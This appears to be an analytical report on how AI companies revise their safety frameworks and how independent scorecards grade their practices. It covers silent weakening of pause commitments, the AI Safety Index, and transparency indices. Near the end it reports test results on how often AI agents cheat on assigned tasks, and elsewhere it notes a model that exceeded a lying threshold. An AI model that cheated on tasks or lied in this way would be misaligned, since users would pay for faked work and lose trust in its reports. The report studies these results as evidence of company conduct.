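Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and none stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

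Low scores on technical questions are partly excusable, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable model. Low scores on governance are harder to excuse, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Competitive pressure is a poor explanation, since appointing an auditor would hardly delay a product. Under-investment or unconcern is a better one, unless the companies have such people and left them out of their safety frameworks.

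Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a company that promises a lot and delivers little can outscore a careful one with a terse framework. They also scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. Their benchmark is deliberately aspirational. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other assessors, who also count research and published test results, rank Google DeepMind well above Meta. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to, which was little even for the leaders.

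Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. A score of this kind expires with the text.

### How to count a change

The Midas Project, a non-profit, maintains the AI Policy Watchtower, a running log of edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. The log shows that unannounced edits happen but not how common they are. To measure that, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks (43 framework files and nine companion documents), along with whatever each company had published to explain each revision. Seven companies had issued at least two labelled versions, which made 19 successive pairs. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs, covering 710 commitments. Five of the other seven pairs were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

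The unit of analysis is the commitment, meaning any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the old version in the new one and gave it one of six outcomes:

- retained, with no material change
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, meaning that it survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section
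- added, for a commitment with no counterpart in the old version

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment without making it weaker or stronger is not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. A change is announced if that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. If a revision has M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, the silent revision rate is

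(S + P) / M on the strict reading, and S / M on the lenient one.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework made 42 material changes. The company announced 18 of them clearly and 14 partially, and said nothing about 10. The rate of unannounced changes was 57% (24/42) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced ones, and 24% (10/42) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

The eight revisions that came with a prose account of the changes made 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The silent share was 64% on the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 30% on the lenient reading, which does not. Across all twelve pairs of framework versions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about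 strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
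| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account |

Companies were not more transparent about a revision when they wrote more about it. Anthropic published some 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its safety framework but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes. Accounts of revisions that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of that.

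### How well the counts hold up

The 75% figure is easy to misread because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, which looks much less like a retreat. A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 framework, and without Meta, weakenings make up about 55% of the changes.

It is doubtful that the additions offset the losses, because the count gives a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise to stop training, and some additions may exist only because new laws in California and Europe called for them. There is firmer evidence that when companies changed an existing promise, they weakened it about three times as often as they strengthened it. Zhu counted promises that were partly weakened and partly strengthened as weakened. Leaving those out lowers the share of changed promises that were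 weakened from 75% to 70%.

A version of Anthropic's Claude coded the material first, Zhu checked and corrected its work, and other runs and versions of Claude recoded all or part of the material. No second person coded it. There is little sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, whose version 3.0 had more commitments coded as weakened than any other revision. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether a company had announced the change. For two models that recoded a sample, agreement on announcements fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate deserves more trust than the lenient one because it moved only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

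The contrast between how companies reported weakenings and strengthenings is less certain. On the lenient reading it almost disappears, with companies silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment but not that it had become weaker. The contrast also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, which in two revisions clearly identified none of its 23 weakenings and 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates of silence are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Companies were also silent about 62% of additions, which they have every reason to advertise, so much of the silence outside Google DeepMind looks like ordinary summarising. The evidence for decoupling, in which a company's public account makes its conduct look better than it is, is therefore fairly strong for Google DeepMind and weak for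 the industry.

Zhu acknowledges that nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for comparable documents in other industries, such as bank risk policies or airline safety manuals, so 64% may be normal. The rate also depends on which revisions are in the sample. Omitting Anthropic's five redlined revisions, where every edit is visible, raises it, while omitting xAI, which explained none of its 88 changes, lowers it. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

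Counts cannot show which changes mattered, and a few of them mattered much more than the rest.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The second version, in October 2024, replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example with temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic's changelog did not mention the substitution and described the update as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training if the model weights were not secure enough.

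Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that as well. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promises to delay in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, defined as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has matched them.

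That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, which is hard to reconcile with the pause commitment it made at the Seoul summit.

One of Anthropic's reasons is that if one company pauses while others press on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also says that ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had turned towards competitiveness. Another reason is that the strictest security it had envisaged, enough to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" according to the research institute RAND. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

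Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a further reason. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article about the Midas Project's findings, quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, this is a serious argument against rigid thresholds, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold have a strong motive to say no if crossing it would be ruinous.

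The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though it grants that readers could easily have got a different impression. Both points seem right. Anthropic broke no rule by changing its policy, but a promise constrains a company very little if the company can withdraw it before having to keep it.

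Competitive pressure explains this revision better than unconcern does. Anthropic still promises to wait when waiting would not lose it the lead, which is close to how a worried team behaves in the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues. But the excuse is weaker because Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a sacrifice it had not yet made. Anthropic says that the dilemma of pausing alone "has not yet arisen" and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

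Anthropic must also now publish a risk report every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body outside the board) must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted it. The company also sets itself public goals, which it can change. Some were easy, such as launching a set of security projects. Another was to find ways around its own biological safeguards more effectively than hundreds of outside testers could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but the goal was specific enough that it could have failed.

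Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework removed the company's obligation to pause. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but every company has always had that freedom.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strong action against extreme risks and chose a panel that largely shares its worries, but the frameworks themselves support much of what the panel said. The clearest case is Meta, whose first framework said "Do not release" for a model it rated as high risk, while the 2026 version says "Deploy with mitigations". Meta disclosed this change in its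 changelog. It was less open in March 2025, when it replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

OpenAI's second framework, published in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI listed this among the twelve changes it announced. The industry's general argument for such clauses is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues attribute this argument to the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger in such a case. Google DeepMind added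 one in 2025.

In principle, such a clause could deter carelessness. A company has less to gain from cutting safeguards if it knows its rivals will match the cut, much as retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But this works only if the company cares whether its rivals keep their safeguards, and if the rivals can see accurately what it has done. If one developer doesn't care, its release lets the others relax their safeguards, and each relaxation then becomes part of the baseline for the next. This weakening seems more likely than deterrence while companies know so little about each other's safeguards.

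Two changes in the second version are missing from OpenAI's list of twelve. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the second version made this discretionary. Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra, a model it had not yet released, came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, the first to do so. In the existing framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at Critical levels if safeguards were inadequate, so it was rewriting its strictest rule just as that rule became relevant. The rewrite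 may tighten the rules or loosen them, and outsiders can only tell which if the company lists the changes.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Until then, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anyone could have argued about whether progress had doubled, but it is very hard to show that a company has misjudged "substantially". The revision also dropped the words "can or", so on a literal reading, a model that could speed up research but has not yet been used for it no longer qualifies. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. In the same revision, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".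 Competition with rivals might explain a higher threshold, but not why a company would stop naming the committee in charge. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026 and, as far as Zhu could find, never published a word about why. Its first draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August 2025 it "may" provide outside experts with unredacted publications and "may" notify the authorities. That version did contain an unusually clear threshold, that a model should lie less than half the time on a standard honesty test called MASK. Gallagher notes that xAI released a model that exceeded it a week later, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding tool. In June 2026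 the company replaced the number with a general procedure for deciding whether risks are acceptable. Since explaining a change costs almost nothing, xAI's silence is better evidence of indifference to outside scrutiny than of competitive pressure.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Two sets of rules now govern revisions. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material". A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest companies. Companies that sign the EU Code must review their framework at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

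Both rules require companies to explain their revisions but not to list each change. A company can therefore comply by writing that it has made its safeguard requirements "more flexible" without identifying the twenty sentences this affected. Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. These eight revisions by different companies give no sign that the law worked, though they are not enough to show that it failed. xAI revised its framework without explanation in June 2026, nearly six months after the duty began. Whether this broke the law would depend on how California reads "material" and whether xAI counts as a large developer.

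The rules may even encourage vagueness, because vague commitments are harder to break. Anthropic already had a detailed policy, but in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 was due to take effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding response to them. In her account, Anthropic is legally bound only by the vaguer document, and the detailed policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says it wanted to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. It has since withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document from the site that hosts it, so readers cannot check its summary of the changes.

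Legal minimums can also lead a company with stricter commitments to loosen them. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework. In 2026 it changed the interval to twelve months, as in the EU Code, and said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline would do most of this with almost no effort, and Anthropic already publishes one for its smaller revisions, but it did not for version 3.0. The AI Office could start sooner, because it receives every update from the companies that signed the Code and could compare the texts itself. Neither step would stop a company from weakening a promise, but the company would have to admit it within days, while its customers, staff and regulators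 could still object.

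## What independent scorecards of company practice have found

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure what AI companies do, as distinct from what their safety frameworks promise. They have mostly turned broad duties into specific questions and searched the companies' own publications for answers. Outsiders can use these scorecards to compare companies and, when the researchers repeat the exercise, to see how each company's score has changed. Both comparisons can mislead, because a score depends on the questions asked and how much a company publishes, as well as on how it behaves.

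### Promises made to the White House

In September 2023, eight companies joined the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The White House had not said how to judge whether a company had met its commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company earned the point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the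 whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some secrecy about security is sensible, and several of the companies with no points hardly develop models of their own. But each point went to at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without making their weights easier to steal.

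Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

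One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, bears directly on under-investment. Wang and colleagues passed a company if it named the team publicly and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI came first in the study overall but scored zero on this indicator, which means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

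The study also has no baseline, so a high score does not show that a company changed its practices after signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company with a high score may have promised what it was already doing, which would still be good conduct.

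### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on far more than their promises, using 37 indicators in six domains. The existential safety domain covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and the current harms domain covers test results, lawsuits and, for the first time, military use.

Institute staff collected evidence until 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI) answered the survey, and the other four companies did not. Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The indicators had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could base a grade on a single fact. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for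 an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It does not publish individual reviewers' grades.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
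| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

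No company scored above D+ on existential safety, the domain closest to the risks that the leading companies call the gravest. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers. Grades are low partly because nobody has yet devised a credible plan that a company could adopt. That does not excuse the six companies that received an F, because any large developer could fund research or give outsiders access to its models.

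On risk assessment, the reviewers complained that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Controlled trials are slow, as Anthropic found. The lack of independent review is harder to excuse, because an outsider can examine a company's methods between launches without delaying a release.

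Reviewers gave some of the lowest grades for documented harm. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Reviewers also cited chatbot-related wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. They criticised Anthropic for military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran, even though the company had kept to its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such cases are better evidence of conduct than policy documents, but a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court decides it, and companies with more users will face more lawsuits.

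### Whether a changed grade means changed conduct

The Future of Life Institute's AI safety index has had four editions. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out in December 2024. *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) followed in July 2025, with grades on the summer web page, *AI Safety Index* (2025). The winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared that December. The companies, indicators and reviewers changed every time.

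| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
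| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the latest edition, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, and it kept its C. If one of five reviewers grading a domain marked OpenAI a full letter lower than before, its overall score would fall by 1/5 × 1/6, or about 0.03, which is the entire decline. Two reviewers had left the panel since December and one had joined, so a change of this size could easily come from the graders.

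The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) give some idea of what caused the fall. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are unlikely to have caused it, because both belong to current harms, where OpenAI rose from C- to C. In risk assessment, OpenAI and Anthropic both fell from B to C+. Yet the institute says that OpenAI now leads that domain because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers, so the most likely explanation for its lower grade is that reviewers now expect more.

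The larger changes in score are probably better evidence of conduct. xAI lost about half a point, and its grades fell in four domains and were already F in the other two. Part of the drop may be because, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey. But it had also been weakening its safety framework without explanation, which any reader could check. Meta answered the survey after not doing so in December, and rose in four domains.

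Even a swing of half a point can be hard to interpret, however. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, and it had no published safety framework at either of the last two editions. The company's care is unlikely to have nearly tripled in five months and then halved. The jump between the first two editions is equally doubtful as a sign of real improvement. Five of the six companies scored higher, OpenAI by 0.78 points, just as the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 34 and changed some of the reviewers. OpenAI had also been penalized for refusing to take part in the first edition, but only by one grade step in one domain, worth about 0.05 points overall.

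Anthropic's grade has barely changed over the past year, at 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. The institute tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards, not against other companies. If reviewers hold those standards fixed, Anthropic took about as much care in 2026 as in 2025 while its models became much more dangerous, which would be a sign of complacency. If reviewers demand more as the models improve, the steady grade means that Anthropic's precautions have roughly kept pace. The published grades are not enough to determine which interpretation is right, but a panel could largely settle the question by regrading last year's evidence alongside this year's.

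### Transparency about models and agents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is older than the AI Safety Index and has a narrower aim. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, how the model performs and what happens once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

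Much of this drop comes from the way the researchers ran the index. In 2024 companies could submit reports containing new information, and they disclosed some on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers also changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They added four companies that scored poorly (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), without which the 2025 average would have been about 49.

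Comparing companies that faced the same changes gives firmer evidence. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. OpenAI and Meta both submitted reports in 2025, so refusing to take part cannot explain their larger falls. Of the six companies the index has scored every time, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. They seem to have become more secretive than their rivals.

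A company can be secretive without being careless about safety, though, and many of the points are for disclosing training data, labour practices or energy use, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM, which is not a frontier developer, scored 95, while xAI scored 14. The five frontier companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all finished in the middle, as would be expected if they disclosed information mainly to protect their reputations. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

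*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), compiled by researchers at Cambridge and other universities, looked at products instead of companies. It covered 30 agents, which are AI systems that use software to carry out tasks for someone, and found that only four had formal safety documents of their own. An agent's developer may reasonably rely in part on the underlying model's system card, but tests of a model that only answers questions will miss many of the ways an agent could go wrong when it sends emails, runs code or spends money. Documenting a product, unlike controlling superintelligence, needs no scientific breakthrough, so under-investment or haste is the more plausible explanation for the missing documents.

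### Disclosure, advocacy and paperwork

All these scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it must assume official statements are true, and that it cannot assess spending on the security of model weights. So a careful company that publishes little will score too low, and a company that exaggerates its precautions may score too high. Chinese developers are especially hard to compare because they work under government rules and standards that replace some of the voluntary commitments common in the United States.

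This objection weakens the scorecards but doesn't make them worthless. Apart from security measures, most precautions work just as well after a company describes them publicly, so a careful company has good reason to describe them, and a company's silence is at least mild evidence against it. Wang and colleagues add that companies can raise their scores by publishing evidence they already have. Silence is stronger evidence against a company that says it is building something dangerous and should be trusted to do so than against one that never asked for the public's trust.

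Another complaint is that the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict rules on AI, and low grades help that campaign. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December 2025 grades, quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Two months later the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The campaigning is also part of the index itself. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, one of the institute's own projects, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

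These two indicators probably had little effect on the grades. They are two of the ten in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted indicators equally, they would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or at most 0.14 points. That is too little to have put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, though it is more than four times the drop that took OpenAI below a C+. The harshness of the grades is more open to doubt than the ranking, because a reviewer who wants regulation may mark every company down, but that alone would not change their order. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method and had no such campaign to promote, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. This agreement is limited support for the ranking, because both teams relied largely on the companies' own documents. For safety frameworks, the institute also took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI,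 which had already scored the frameworks.

The most damaging objection is that the index rewards documentation. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although it had dropped its pause commitment in between and one reviewer said that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's rose from D+ to C- after it dropped its rule against releasing high-risk models. Both companies had published longer and more detailed documents, and the reviewers evidently gave the detail more weight than the lost promises. The lost promises are better evidence of a change in priorities, because keeping a promise to stop could have required a far greater sacrifice than writing a detailed document.

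Giving the domains equal weight makes the problem worse, because information sharing, the best domain for each of the top three companies, counts as much as existential safety, their worst. Reviewers did sometimes judge conduct as well as written policy. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The grades for governance and current harms are therefore better evidence about complacency than the overall grade, because reviewers had some record of conduct to judge in those domains.

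### Testing the models themselves

Another approach is to test the models instead of relying on documents. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which includes how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. Across 25 scenarios, according to the tracker and East Money's report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

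No company can improve these figures by writing a better policy. They cast doubt on some of the rankings above, since OpenAI does better than Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index. Google's results make it hard to give the whole company a single grade, because one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as another. Perhaps Google took more care with its flagship than with the cheaper Flash, or perhaps more capable models have less need to cheat because they can do the work honestly. The cheating rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

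In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness, closely follow a model's general capability. They collected the results of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Because they often agreed closely, a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

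A simple equation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model's safety score S depends on its capability C like this:

S = a + bC + r,

where a and b are the same for all models and r is whatever capability does not explain. Suppose also that b is 0.8, and that a company's new model gains 20 points in capability and 18 points in safety. Its extra capability would have brought 0.8 × 20 = 16 of those points anyway, so special attention to safety can account for at most 2. These numbers are invented, but a company that advertised the 18 points would be claiming credit for a great deal that came free.

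In the same study, however, scores on some tests of resistance to misuse were only weakly related to capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more. Gains that come with capability can still improve safety. If a better model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer, whatever its developer intended. The subtraction may also give companies too little credit, because those with the most capable models may spend the most on safety, and b would then include some of the effect of that effort.

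Companies can also raise a safety score by training a model on material that resembles the test. Outsiders can seldom rule this out because, as Wan and colleagues found, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its evaluations. The problem also affects the AI Safety Index, where four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results. A company's grade for current harms may therefore rise simply because it has trained a stronger model.

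Later work has not produced a measure that avoids these difficulties. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that developers rarely report how frontier models perform on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. It also describes recent research in which improving one quality, such as safety, made another, such as accuracy, worse.

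Trade-offs between safety and usefulness may be the best evidence of how much a developer cares about safety. Even an unconcerned developer would make its agents cheat less often, because customers do not want to pay for faked work. But a company that accepts a less accurate or less helpful model in return for a safer one gives up something its customers would have paid for. Testers could look for such choices by comparing models of similar capability and reporting what each gained in safety and lost in usefulness, but none of the scorecards described here does this.

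## How much staff, research and computing power goes to safety

Skilled researchers and computer chips are scarce at every frontier developer, so a company that assigns them to safety usually has to take them from other work. How it divides them is therefore better evidence of its priorities than a policy document, which takes little effort to write. But the companies publish few figures on this division, and outsiders who try to estimate it must first decide what counts as safety work.

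### Who counts as safety staff

The narrowest count of safety staff includes only alignment researchers. A broader one adds engineers who protect model weights from theft, people who build filters to block requests for help with weapons, policy staff, and moderators who deal with abusive content. All of them may prevent harm, but a company would need security engineers and moderators even if its leaders dismissed the risk of catastrophe, because theft and scandal are bad for business. A narrow count is therefore better evidence of how seriously a company takes extreme risks than a broad one, which better reflects its general care.

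The number of safety staff can also grow while their share of the company shrinks. If a company's safety staff doubles from 100 to 200 while its total staff grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the safety staff's share of the total falls from 10% to 5%. Both the company and its critics could then cite accurate figures to support opposite conclusions.

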